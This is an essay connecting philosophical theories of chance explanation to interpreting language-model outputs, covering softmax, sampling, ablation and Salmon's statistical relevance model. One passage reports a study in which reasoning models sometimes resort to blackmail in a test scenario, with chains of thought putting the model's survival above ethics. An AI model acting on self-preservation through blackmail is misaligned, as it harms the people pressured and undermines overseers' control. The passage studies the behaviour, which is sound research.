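# What counts as explaining a language model's output when the output is probabilistic

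## What is statistical about a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In ordinary use, the software around the model picks each next piece partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. Explaining why the model gave a particular answer therefore means explaining a chance outcome. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1960s about what such an explanation looks like, and some doubt that there can be one.

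Their disagreement bears on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Whether an explanation of that behaviour succeeds depends on which fact about the model it is meant to explain, and on what standard an explanation has to meet when that fact is probabilistic.

### How a model produces an output

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the network computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give these scores their usual name, logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

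pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a positive number that the user or the application sets. Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take an invented model that has only three tokens to choose from. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is" it gives Canberra a logit of 4, Sydney 2 and Melbourne 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99, so Canberra's probability is 54.6 / 62.99, or 0.867. The same sum at two other temperatures gives:

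| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Canberra's logit is 2 higher than Sydney's, so the ratio of their probabilities is exp(2 / T), which is about 7 to 1 at temperature 1, 55 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and under 3 to 1 at temperature 2. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no temperature reduces a token's probability to zero. Some applications exclude unlikely tokens in a separate step, for instance by keeping only the few most probable tokens and rescaling their probabilities. The invented model has no such cut-off.

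A decoding method then uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it involves no chance, and the invented model would always answer Canberra. Jurafsky and Martin say that people rarely use it with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The common method is sampling, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes as a lookup. The sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. At temperature 1, Canberra occupies the line up to 0.867, Sydney runs from there to 0.984, and Melbourne has the rest, so a draw of 0.90 gives Sydney. At temperature 0.5, Canberra's stretch reaches 0.982, so the same draw gives Canberra.

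The drawn number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. (Whether this counts as chance is a separate dispute.) If the model, the text, the settings and the numerical details of the computation all stay the same, the network computes the same logits every time. Only the draw can then vary, so the same seed gives the same output. Hydari and Iqbal add that commercial services often break these conditions in ways that no seed controls. For example, a provider may process one user's request in a batch with other people's, which can shift the probabilities slightly before sampling.

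To produce a longer output, the system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given everything before it. The number of possible outputs grows very fast with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are nearly 10⁹⁴ different 20-token continuations. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* shows that even if implausible tokens together hold only 3 per cent of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one.

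### The draw and the prompts

A model's behaviour also varies because people send it different prompts. Suppose that nine users in ten send the bare prompt about Australia's capital, and the tenth mentions the Sydney Opera House first, which raises the probability that the model answers Sydney from 0.117 to 0.6 (another invented figure). Overall, the model answers Sydney about 17 per cent of the time, although each user's chance of getting that answer was either 11.7 or 60 per cent.

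A percentage in a report on a model's behaviour is not evidence that anything in the model happened by chance. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, but a model using it will still name Sydney as the capital of Australia 10 per cent of the time if it gives that answer to the 10 per cent of users who mention the Opera House and answers Canberra to everyone else.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with a standard result, the law of total variance. Let A be the score of one answer, say 1 for Sydney and 0 for anything else. Then

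total variance of A = variance, across prompts, of the average A + average, across prompts, of the variance of A

Wang uses "data noise" for variation that comes from the choice of prompts, and "prediction noise" for variation in the answers to a fixed prompt. In the Opera House example, prediction noise makes up about 85 per cent of the total under sampling and none of it under greedy decoding. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions from real benchmarks, prediction noise was usually the larger part. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

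Wang also observes that a researcher can ask a model the same question repeatedly with no trace of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person or a medical treatment. The philosophical literature on chance explanation developed around medical cases, such as a patient who recovers from an infection after taking penicillin, where nobody can repeat the treatment under the same conditions. Anyone with access to a language model's logits can read the next-token probabilities off the softmax, and anyone else can estimate them by sampling repeatedly. Disputes about how to explain a model's output are therefore seldom about what the probabilities were.

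### What "why did the model do that?" asks about

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever someone cites to explain it the explanans. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim used both terms in a 1948 paper that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, set the pattern for most later discussion. The terms are useful here because the everyday question about a model's behaviour does not distinguish between three explananda.

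Suppose a user types the prompt about Australia, gets Sydney and asks why. The user may be asking about the sampled output, the word that came up on that occasion. The logits cannot fully explain it, because they are identical when the model writes Canberra.

A developer looking at the same answer may want to know why the output distribution gives Sydney a probability of 0.117 on this prompt rather than, say, 0.001. This question would make just as much sense if the model had sampled Canberra. A good answer might cite the training text, in which Sydney appears near "Australia" very often, or some part of the network that raises Sydney's logit.

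A company that monitors its product is more likely to ask about a rate over an input population, meaning a set of prompts together with how often each one occurs. It might ask, for example, why the model answers Sydney in 17 per cent of requests. Part of the answer concerns the users, because the rate would fall if fewer of them mentioned the Opera House, even if the model stayed the same. The rate also depends on which population somebody chose to count over.

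A sentence that looks like the reason for a model's output in one transcript can have little effect on how often the model produces that output. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, in a test scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail. Some of the chains contain sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which someone reading a single transcript would naturally cite as the reason for what followed. Macar and colleagues took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four models and regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence onward. They then compared how often the various endings occurred with a sentence's content present and with it absent. Sentences about self-preservation made only a tiny difference, a KL divergence of about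 0.001 to 0.003 (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical). Sentences that laid out a plan made more difference.

This is good evidence about the distribution of endings but weaker evidence about any one transcript, because the sentence may still have changed how that run ended.

### What interpretability researchers do

Interpretability explanations usually cite components, the internal parts of the network. A component may be a neuron, which computes a single number, or an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It may also be a learned feature, a pattern of activity over many neurons that responds to some property of the text, such as being about Australia. A component's activation is its value on a particular text.

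The simplest way to find out what a component does is ablation, which means removing its contribution, or replacing it with a baseline value, and seeing what changes. Suppose that ablating one attention head in the invented model lowers Canberra's logit from 4 to 2. At temperature 1, Canberra and Sydney then tie at 0.468 each and Melbourne gets 0.063. The head affects the output distribution, but on a draw of 0.30 the model writes Canberra with or without it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, also describe a practical weakness of ablation. A single neuron often helps to encode several things at once, so disabling it disturbs more than the function under study.

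Activation patching is more selective. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", where it favours Berlin. The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the France prompt. If the probability of Paris rises sharply, that component carries information about the country and the rest of the network uses it. By repeating this for many components, the researcher gradually identifies which ones affect the answer.

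Such an experiment typically measures the probability of a token or the difference between two logits, neither of which depends on a random draw. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build this practice into their definitions. They define the model as the network that returns a probability distribution, and treat the sampling method as part of a larger system built around it. Mechanistic interpretability, in their account, explains why the model's output distribution is as it is. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) also separates the model, which represents a distribution, from the users and applications that sample from it. If this distinction is right, the field can answer the developer who asks about 0.117, but can give at best part of an answer to the user who got Sydney.

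An explanation of a network should also be faithful, that is, it should fit what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. A list of the numbers 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 would be behaviourally faithful to the invented model on its one prompt, but it would not explain how the model computes them.

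Researchers commonly describe their aim as causal and mechanistic. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the field as seeking the kind of explanation biologists give when they show how organised, interacting parts produce a phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations that cite only a statistical connection, such as explaining ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature. Millière and Buckner adopt the philosopher James Woodward's test for whether a connection is causal. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while everything else stays fixed. The test therefore covers two things we might want to explain, the sampled output and the distribution it is drawn from. The ablated attention head passes the test for the distribution but,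 on a draw of 0.30, fails it for the sampled output.

### Four views of chance explanation

Calling an explanation causal doesn't settle what it must do when the outcome it explains is a matter of chance. Hempel held that an explanation must show that the outcome was to be expected, so a chance outcome can be explained only by facts that make it highly probable. Wesley Salmon responded with the statistical relevance view, on which an explanation cites the factors that change the outcome's probability, whether they raise or lower it. Other philosophers hold that we explain a chance outcome by describing the process that produces the probabilities and adding that this outcome occurred, however unlikely it was. The most sceptical philosophers accept that we can explain why the probabilities are what they are, but deny that anything explains why a single draw came out one way and not another.

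## The view that an explanation must make the outcome probable

Hempel published the first detailed model of statistical explanation in 1962 and a much improved version in 1965. He held that an ordinary explanation of an event is a deductive argument from laws and particular facts to the event. According to Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the subject, other philosophers probably thought that relaxing this pattern slightly would cover chance events too. Hempel was apparently the first to notice how much trouble this causes.

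The relaxed pattern is the inductive-statistical model:

1. The probability that an F is a G is r, where r is close to 1.
2. b is an F.
3. So, with probability r, b is a G.

Hempel's main example is John Jones, who catches a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers quickly. F is having the infection and taking penicillin, G is recovering quickly, and r is the high probability that a patient treated this way recovers quickly. On Hempel's view, to explain the recovery is to show that anyone who knew the premises beforehand would have been right to expect it, so r has to be high. If penicillin cured only one patient in four, the premises would have been grounds for expecting Jones to stay ill, so they would not explain his recovery.

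For the invented model, F is the condition of being run on the prompt "The capital of Australia is" at temperature 1, G is writing "Canberra", and r is 0.867. Hempel required only that r be "fairly close to 1", so the output "Canberra" plausibly qualifies, but "Sydney", with a probability of 0.117, does not.

### How new information can undo an explanation

A sound deductive argument stays sound whatever true premises we add, but a probabilistic argument can stop supporting its conclusion. Railton's *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978) illustrates this with infectious mononucleosis, in which 99 per cent of patients develop swollen lymph glands. Suppose Jones catches the disease and develops swollen glands. On Hempel's model, the disease and the 0.99 probability of swelling explain the outcome.

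Now suppose Jones's medical history includes an earlier bout of mononucleosis without swelling, and that such patients have a probability of only 0.1 of swelling the next time. This information supports an argument, with a probability of 0.9, that Jones's glands would not swell. The premises of the two arguments are all true, yet their conclusions contradict each other. Hempel called this the ambiguity of inductive-statistical explanation. The penicillin case has the same problem, since some strains of streptococcus resist penicillin.

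The standard rule in inductive logic for such conflicts is to use all the available evidence. Hempel could not adopt this rule unchanged, because someone who asks why Jones's glands swelled already knows that they did, and adding that fact to the premises would make the argument trivial. His weaker rule, the requirement of maximal specificity, roughly requires us to assign the case to the narrowest class that our present beliefs place it in and that changes the probability of the outcome. Classes defined by the outcome itself, such as "patients whose glands swelled", do not count.

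For Jones, the narrowest class is patients who had the disease before without swelling. The first explanation fails because it used a broader class, and the probability of swelling in the narrower class is only 0.1, which is too low to provide another explanation. The swelling therefore loses its explanation when someone reads the medical file, although nothing about Jones has changed. Hempel accepted this. He held that a deductive explanation can be true whether or not anyone knows it, but that a statistical explanation of a single event is acceptable only relative to a body of knowledge.

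Railton finds this unacceptable, and argues that both the relativity and the demand for high probability arise because Hempel's arguments are inductive. Railton's own model is based on a deductive argument and requires neither the relativity nor a high probability.

Records of a language model's behaviour can produce the same reversal. Across all users in the Opera House example, the model answers Canberra about 80 per cent of the time. An engineer who knows only that somebody asked for the capital could explain the answer by citing that figure. If the log then shows that this user mentioned the Opera House, the probability drops to 40 per cent or less, and the engineer no longer has an explanation. But once an engineer has the whole prompt and the logits, only learning the draw, or the seed behind it, could still change the probability. Jones's doctors can never be sure that they have all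 the relevant facts, so dependence on what we happen to know is a smaller problem here than in medicine.

### A reason to want high probability

In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) defends the high-probability requirement but agrees with Hempel's critics that explanations are not inferences. We infer something to find out whether it is true, but we ask for an explanation of something we already know to be true, as when we ask why Jones recovered. A high probability makes an inference safer, but that is no reason to require one in an explanation.

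Mellor's own argument starts from the idea that we want an explanation when something happened that, for all we know about its background, might not have happened. A sufficient cause removes that possibility, because given the cause the event had to happen. Facts that give the event a probability below 1 can only reduce the possibility, and they reduce it more as the probability rises. Mellor suggests that we might start to call the result an explanation at a probability of one half, since below that the same facts make the event less likely to happen than not.

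The second argument is that no theory of explanation should count something as explaining an event if it would equally have explained the event not happening. Deductive explanations automatically meet this requirement. Richard Jeffrey, one of Hempel's critics, acknowledged that his own view does not. To explain why two tosses of a coin produced at least one head, Jeffrey would describe the random process and its probabilities, and he would give the same description if both tosses had come up tails. Someone who lists a model's logits to explain why it answered "Sydney" would likewise give the same list if it had answered "Canberra".

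Railton agrees with Jeffrey on this point and gives the example of a genuinely random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's model, we can explain why the wheel halted on red but could never explain why it halted on black, although the mechanism is the same in both cases. We also cannot explain why it halted at any particular stop, since each has a probability of only 0.01, even though the wheel can only halt on red by halting at a particular red stop.

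Mellor's answer to the second difficulty is that, strictly, we explain only facts about an event, never the whole event. Suppose that a fair coin lands tails ten times in a row. The probability that the sequence would be all tails was 1 in 1,024, and the probability that it would not be all heads was 1,023 in 1,024. The coin's fairness explains why the sequence is not all heads, but not why it is all tails. Similarly, we can explain why the wheel halted on red without explaining why it halted at the 37th red stop, and we may be able to explain why somebody died without explaining why it happened at a full moon.

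This works, but elitists have to be careful, because every outcome, however improbable, has some description that makes it probable. When the invented model writes Sydney, for example, it also names a city other than Melbourne, which had a probability of 0.984. So Hempel's model can always explain something about an output. An elitist therefore has to take the description from the question asked. If a user asks why the language model wrote Sydney, an explanation of why it didn't write Melbourne doesn't answer the question.

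Mellor's position implies that there is no explanation for the wheel stopping on black. This is consistent, because Mellor does not accept Jeffrey's view that a full account of the process must be an explanation because nobody could say more. But the position is harder to accept if we repaint the wheel. If 49 of the 100 stops are black, landing on black has no explanation, and if 51 are black, it has one, though the wheel turns exactly as before. Mellor treats one half as a reasonable place to start rather than a sharp boundary, but any threshold will produce some case like this. I think the wheel example defeats the claim that improbable outcomes have no explanation at all, unless one already accepts Mellor's test. It does not defeat the weaker claim that probable outcomes have better explanations.

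### The argument from statistical physics

*Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (Strevens 2000) defends that weaker claim. Strevens introduced the name elitism for the view that, other things equal, an explanation is better the more probable it makes the outcome. The opposing view, egalitarianism, is that we can explain probable and improbable outcomes equally well. Strevens defends a moderate elitism, on which the wheel's mechanism explains a halt on black, but not as well as it explains a halt on red. Moderate elitists can't use Mellor's test, because they allow the same facts to explain both results, so Strevens argues from the history of physics instead.

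In the nineteenth century, the theory that heat is the motion of molecules competed with the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. The molecular theory alone showed only that moving molecules might produce the behaviour physicists observed. Statistical mechanics added that they were overwhelmingly likely to produce it. For example, if someone removes a partition confining a gas to one part of a box, the gas will almost certainly spread through the whole box. Strevens argues that this high probability raised the molecular theory's explanatory power to the level of the caloric theory's and eventually above it. If egalitarianism were true, he says, showing that the molecules might behave this way would have explained just as much.

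*There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* (Woodward 2025) reconstructs a second argument from Strevens. Suppose the gas stayed where it was. Statistical mechanics gives this outcome a tiny but positive probability, so an egalitarian must say that the theory would explain it perfectly well. If a theory gains support from whatever it explains, the stationary gas would then support statistical mechanics, but any physicist would count it heavily against the theory.

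Skow (2013), in *The Role of Chance in Explanation*, considers why ice cubes melt in warm water. They melt because melting increases total entropy, and an increase in entropy is very likely. Skow suggests that this high chance helps to explain the melting because it implies that the melting was almost necessary. This is close to Mellor's idea of narrowing a gap.

### Correct probabilities or high ones

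The gas is a poor test of whether physicists valued high probabilities, because the correct probability there is also high. A fair test needs a successful theory that gives low or middling probabilities to the outcomes it covers. Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, finds such theories in biology. In the textbook version of Mendel's genetics, if two brown-eyed parents each carry one brown-eye and one blue-eye version of the gene, each of their children has a 0.25 probability of having blue eyes. Biologists accepted the theory because 0.25 is correct. A rival theory that put the figure at 0.9 would have made each blue-eyed child far more probable, but it would have predicted too many blue-eyed children across families.

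An elitist can reply that biologists were explaining the proportion of children with blue eyes, not the eye color of a single child. Among thousands of children of such parents, the share with blue eyes will very probably be close to a quarter. Woodward objects that every probability assignment makes some range of results highly probable. For example, 20 tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly give between 2 and 18 heads, and will give between 6 and 14 with a probability of about 0.96. Elitists would need a principled way to choose the range. Once they have one, their advice about which theory to accept looks much like an ordinary statistical test, which doesn't use the concept of explanation.

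So Clatterbuck's examples are good evidence about why scientists accept theories, but weaker evidence that a low probability explains a single outcome. Biologists could accept that a child had a 0.25 probability of having blue eyes and still doubt that this explains why the child has them.

Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, answers the argument from physics more directly. Egalitarians can accept that a probability explains better than a bare possibility. On Railton's view, which Elliott uses as the model of egalitarianism, a complete explanation gives the exact chance and the laws behind it. If an atom had a 10 per cent chance of decaying, "it might decay" and "its chance was above 5 per cent" are both incomplete. Statistical mechanics improved on the bare molecular theory because it supplied the missing probabilities, and it would have been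 an improvement even if those probabilities had been low.

Elliott also responds to Skow's simpler version of the argument from evidence. In his example, an atom decays quickly, which one theory had given a high chance and another a low chance. We should clearly believe the first theory, and Skow says this is because it explains the decay better. But ordinary probability theory leads to the same conclusion without mentioning explanation. If the chances were 0.9 and 0.1, and we began with equal confidence in the two theories, then by Bayes' theorem we should be 90 per cent confident in the first after seeing the decay.

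Skow's argument also has to assume that we should believe the theory that would give us the deepest understanding if it were true. Elliott thinks this is false and gives counterexamples, including one about starlight. Some creationists hold that the universe is at most 10,000 years old and that we can see very distant stars because light used to travel much faster. We reject this theory because it is implausible, though if true it would explain the starlight about as well as the accepted theory, in which the universe is 13.8 billion years old and light has had time to reach us.

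The example depends on a judgement about depth of understanding, which Elliott admits is a vague notion, but I find it convincing. It removes a main reason to accept moderate elitism without showing that the view is false. Mellor's first argument is unaffected, since it does not depend on how we choose between theories. Whether to accept that argument depends on whether explaining a chance event means reducing the possibility that it could have gone otherwise. Anyone who thinks a full description of the chances is enough to explain the event will see no reason to prefer high chances.

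### What this view explains about a language model

Elitism suits interpretability work that aims to predict a model's most likely output. Mellor points out that "explanation" can refer either to the new fact somebody cites or to that fact together with all the relevant background. The new fact should raise the outcome's probability, and the fact and background together should make it high. The attention head whose removal lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.867 to 0.468 meets the first condition, and the head plus the rest of the network meets the second, so together they explain "Canberra" well. The same head lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.468 to 0.117. Nothing about the network explains "Sydney" on Hempel's or Mellor's version of elitism, but the logits do explain it on Strevens's version, though poorly.

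Under greedy decoding, an account that correctly identifies the most probable token is an ordinary deductive explanation of the output. With sampling, the quality of the explanation depends on the temperature. Above a temperature of about 4.2, no city's probability reaches one half, so Mellor's version leaves every answer unexplained, even though the network and its logits have not changed. Woodward makes a similar complaint using an example from physics. Quantum mechanics may give a particle a probability of 0.5 of passing through one barrier and 0.8 of passing through another. It seems pointless to say that the theory explains the first case less well when it specifies exactly what both probabilities depend on. That complaint is fair if we are judging an account of the network, but weaker if we are explaining one answer, because at low temperature the explanation leaves the user with fewer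 questions about that answer.

The exact text of a long output is usually improbable, like any single stop of the wheel. If each token of a 100-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the exact text had a probability of about 1 in 38,000. An elitist cannot explain why the model produced those exact words, but can explain why the answer named Canberra if the model was very likely to name it.

Leaving "Sydney" unexplained is acceptable when the question is about what the model usually does. A developer who wants to know how the network retrieves capitals can ignore the occasional Sydney. A company that only counts answers doesn't need each one explained either. If the model answers the bare prompt 10,000 times, the probability that it writes Sydney between 1,100 and 1,240 times is about 0.97, so Hempel's model can explain a total in that range even though it can't explain any of the individual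 Sydney answers. A user who got Sydney once may also be satisfied to hear that it was an unlucky draw.

The requirement that an explanation make the outcome probable is unacceptable when an improbable output is the reason for the inquiry. Suppose a safety team is investigating a dangerous answer that a language model gives to a certain prompt once in 10,000 runs. Hempel had a separate, deductive account of how to explain statistical laws, so someone who accepts the requirement can still help the team explain why the probability was one in 10,000 and not zero. But on Hempel's view, even a complete explanation of that probability would not explain why the model gave the answer.

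## The view that an explanation lists the factors that change the probability

Hempel's standard rules out explanations of improbable outcomes. Salmon's first objection to it, in a 1963 paper, was that it also accepts arguments that explain nothing. In one of several examples in Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1970), John Jones, this time with a cold, recovers within a week, and his recovery is explained by his taking vitamin C, since almost all colds clear up within a week of taking it. This meets Hempel's conditions, but almost all colds clear up within a week anyway. Henry Kyburg, commenting on the 1963 paper, showed that deductive explanations have the same fault. A sample of table salt's dissolving in water is explained by a dissolving spell somebody cast on it, since all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. In another of Salmon's examples, a man's avoiding pregnancy is explained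 by his regularly taking his wife's birth control pills.

The premises of these arguments are true, and anyone who knew them beforehand would have been right to expect the outcome. But the vitamin, the spell and the pills made no difference to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Salmon's later summary that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

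Such explanations are easy to produce from a language model's logs. Suppose that adding "please" to the prompt about Australia leaves the invented model's probabilities unchanged, so that about 87 per cent of prompts with "please" still get the answer Canberra. Hempel's model then lets us explain one of those answers by citing the word "please".

Papineau (1985), in *Probabilities and Causes*, considers this fault trivial to repair. Hempel already required an explanation to include every relevant factor, so he only had to add that it must leave out irrelevant ones. Salmon himself describes a similar amendment. The examples therefore refute Hempel's model as he wrote it, but an elitist can accept them and still require an explanation to make the outcome highly probable.

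Salmon argues against that demand with other examples, such as paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, and only about a quarter of them do, according to *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon's later history of the subject. So a doctor should predict that a given patient with untreated latent syphilis won't develop paresis. Yet if the patient does, the syphilis seems to explain it, because syphilis made paresis much more likely than it is for people in general.

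The syphilis may be only part of the explanation, if some undiscovered factor determines who falls in the unlucky quarter. Salmon responds with the example of an atom that decays in an alloy of uranium and lead. Learning that the atom was uranium-238 helps explain the decay, since the lead is stable, but any given uranium-238 atom is still very unlikely to decay in a particular minute. According to physics, nothing further distinguishes the atoms that decay from those that don't.

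### The statistical relevance model

For Salmon, an explanation answers a question of the form "Why does this member of class A have property B?" A further property C is statistically relevant to B within A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

That is, B is more common or less common among the members of A that have C than in A as a whole. A class is homogeneous for B if no further factor can divide it into parts with different probabilities of B. Factors that we can identify only by looking at the outcome don't count. An explanation divides A into homogeneous classes, gives the probability of B in each, and says which class the case belongs to.

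The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to Hempel's example of Jones, a patient with a streptococcus infection. Suppose only two things affect the chance of a quick recovery: whether the patient takes penicillin, and whether the strain resists it. These give four groups of patients, but penicillin helps only against a non-resistant strain, so three of the groups have the same probability of recovery. The explanation therefore uses two classes, treated patients with a non-resistant strain and everybody else, and places Jones in one of them.

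The explanation must not divide "everybody else" any further. Salmon bans irrelevant divisions partly because they leave fewer cases from which to estimate each probability. They can also leave things with different probabilities in the same class. For example, separating salt under a spell from all other substances puts ordinary salt in the same class as sand and gold.

A class is also homogeneous when all its members have B. All table salt dissolves in water, so the probability of dissolving is 1 in every part, however we divide the samples.

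Salmon required classes that are homogeneous in fact, as he took uranium-238 atoms to be, but he also named two weaker conditions. A class is epistemically homogeneous if we don't know how to make a relevant division, even if we suspect that there is one. It is practically homogeneous if we know what would divide it but can't feasibly find out which case belongs where, as with the exact motion of a tossed coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that explanations in medicine or social science ever meet the strict requirement, because there are always further factors, such as the state of the patient's immune system. Language models come much closer, because only the sampler's draw could further divide runs with the same prompt and settings.

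### Why the probability need not rise

Salmon denies that an explanation is an argument. He describes a game in which someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, so the overall probability of heads is 0.5. If the second coin lands heads, naming it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. This would be a bad argument for expecting heads, but Salmon counts it as an explanation. He then adds a fair coin to the game. If that coin lands heads, naming it leaves the probability at 0.5, and Salmon still counts this as an explanation because it places the toss in a homogeneous class.

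The Opera House example works the same way. Across all requests, the model answers Sydney with a probability of about 0.165. The probability is 0.6 in the class of requests that mention the Opera House and 0.117 in the class of requests that don't. If a user who typed the bare prompt gets Sydney, the explanation is that the request belonged to the second class, in which that answer is less likely than it is overall.

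The same information would equally have explained the output "Canberra", which Mellor's test forbids. Salmon accepts this. He says that someone with such an explanation knows every relevant factor and the right odds for a bet on any case, and he asks what more anyone could want. Mellor would want to know why the event happened when it might not have, and a developer would want to know why those are the right odds.

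### How much a set of factors explains

The psychologist James Greeno proposed a way to measure how much a theory of this kind explains. *Theoretical Entities in Statistical Explanation* (1970) bases the measure on the information that the theory transmits from the explaining variables to the explained ones. Shalizi, in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, a review of Salmon's work, writes it in the modern form:

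transmitted information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the outcome, X is the set of factors the explanation cites, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X.

If we only ask whether the invented model answers Sydney, the entropy across all requests is 0.647 bits. It is 0.971 bits among requests that mention the Opera House and 0.521 among the others. Weighted by their shares of requests, one tenth and nine tenths, these average 0.566 bits. Knowing whether a request mentions the Opera House therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.081 bits, or about an eighth.

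Now suppose that half of the users mention the Opera House. The transmitted information rises to 0.196 bits, although the model responds to each prompt exactly as before. *On an Information-Theoretic Model of Explanation* objects that a theory's explanatory power should not depend on how often its initial conditions occur. The objection is right if we are judging an explanation of the network. It is weaker for a company that wants to know what drives the variation in its own traffic, since that depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs.

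Greeno's measure also doesn't rate the explanation of a single answer. *Evaluation of statistical hypotheses using information transmitted* (1970) argues that rating a theory's overall power is less problematic and more useful than rating explanations of single occurrences. Jeffrey explained coin tosses by describing the random process. Shalizi points out that this description transmits no information, because it cites no factor that varies, even though no stronger explanation is possible.

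### Screening off, and why it was not enough

A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but it doesn't explain the storm. Salmon dealt with such cases by a relation called screening off, which he took from his teacher Hans Reichenbach. D screens off C from B within A if

P(B | A, C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C)

Suppose a storm follows 80 per cent of sharp falls in air pressure but only 70 per cent of falls in the barometer reading, because the instrument sometimes malfunctions. Once we know that the pressure has fallen sharply, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whatever the barometer shows. If we know only the reading, learning about the pressure still changes the probability. The pressure therefore screens off the barometer, and Salmon's rule is to remove the barometer from the explanation.

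He hoped that relations like this would capture causation without a separate causal concept, but admitted that he would have serious misgivings about his theory if they couldn't. They can't, because different causal structures can produce the same pattern of relevance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For example, if barometer readings changed the air pressure, which then caused storms, the pressure would still screen off the readings from the storms.

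Salmon himself relied on more than observed frequencies. In one of his examples, two actors fall ill after sharing a meal of spoiled food, and the theatre cancels the play. The cancellation is evidence of their illness, even for someone who knows about the meal. To show that the cancellation is irrelevant, Salmon has to imagine an experiment in which somebody decides whether to cancel the play regardless of the actors' health.

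Also, some common causes don't screen off their effects from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* gives Salmon's example of a photon that collides with an electron. The energies of the two particles afterwards must add up to roughly the photon's original energy, so knowing one helps us predict the other even when we know about the collision. By 1978, Salmon no longer believed that a list of relevant factors was a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation". He still wanted the list, but he also wanted a causal explanation of why those factors were relevant.

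Salmon turned to causal processes, which carry a change from one place to another. A red filter over a rotating spotlight makes the beam red from the filter to the wall. Red cellophane stuck on the wall turns the moving spot red only while the spot crosses it. The beam is therefore a causal process, unlike the spot. Salmon later defined causal processes by the physical quantities they transmit, such as energy or momentum.

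But a process can carry irrelevant things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Christopher Hitchcock's example of a cue ball that passes momentum and a smudge of blue chalk to another ball. Only the momentum explains how the second ball moves, but the idea of a transmitted mark doesn't distinguish the momentum from the chalk. Similarly, we could follow signals through every layer of a neural network without learning which of them affect the answer.

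### Components across many prompts

Over a varied set of prompts, a component's activation can easily be statistically relevant to the output. Suppose the invented model has a feature that is active exactly when the prompt mentions the Opera House. The feature is then as relevant to the answer "Sydney" as the mention itself. Interpretability researchers look for related correlations with probing experiments, which train a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from the activations.

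The model could also have a second feature that is active on exactly the same prompts but that no later part of the network uses. By Salmon's criterion, it would be just as relevant as the first. Statistics can separate a barometer's reading from the air pressure because barometers occasionally break down, but these two features are never active separately, so neither screens off the other. Ablation would distinguish them, since removing the unused feature would not change the output.

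A finished explanation in Salmon's sense would not need to mention the network's internal workings. Shalizi describes the ideal division as one that groups two cases together whenever they give the outcome the same probability. For a language model, this means sorting prompts by how probable they make the output "Sydney". Two networks that assign the same probabilities would produce the same sorting, even if they worked differently inside.

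### Components on a single prompt

The difficulty is greater when the question is about one prompt. Let A be the set of all runs of the invented model on the bare prompt, at temperature 1 and with the same weights (the numbers the model learns in training).

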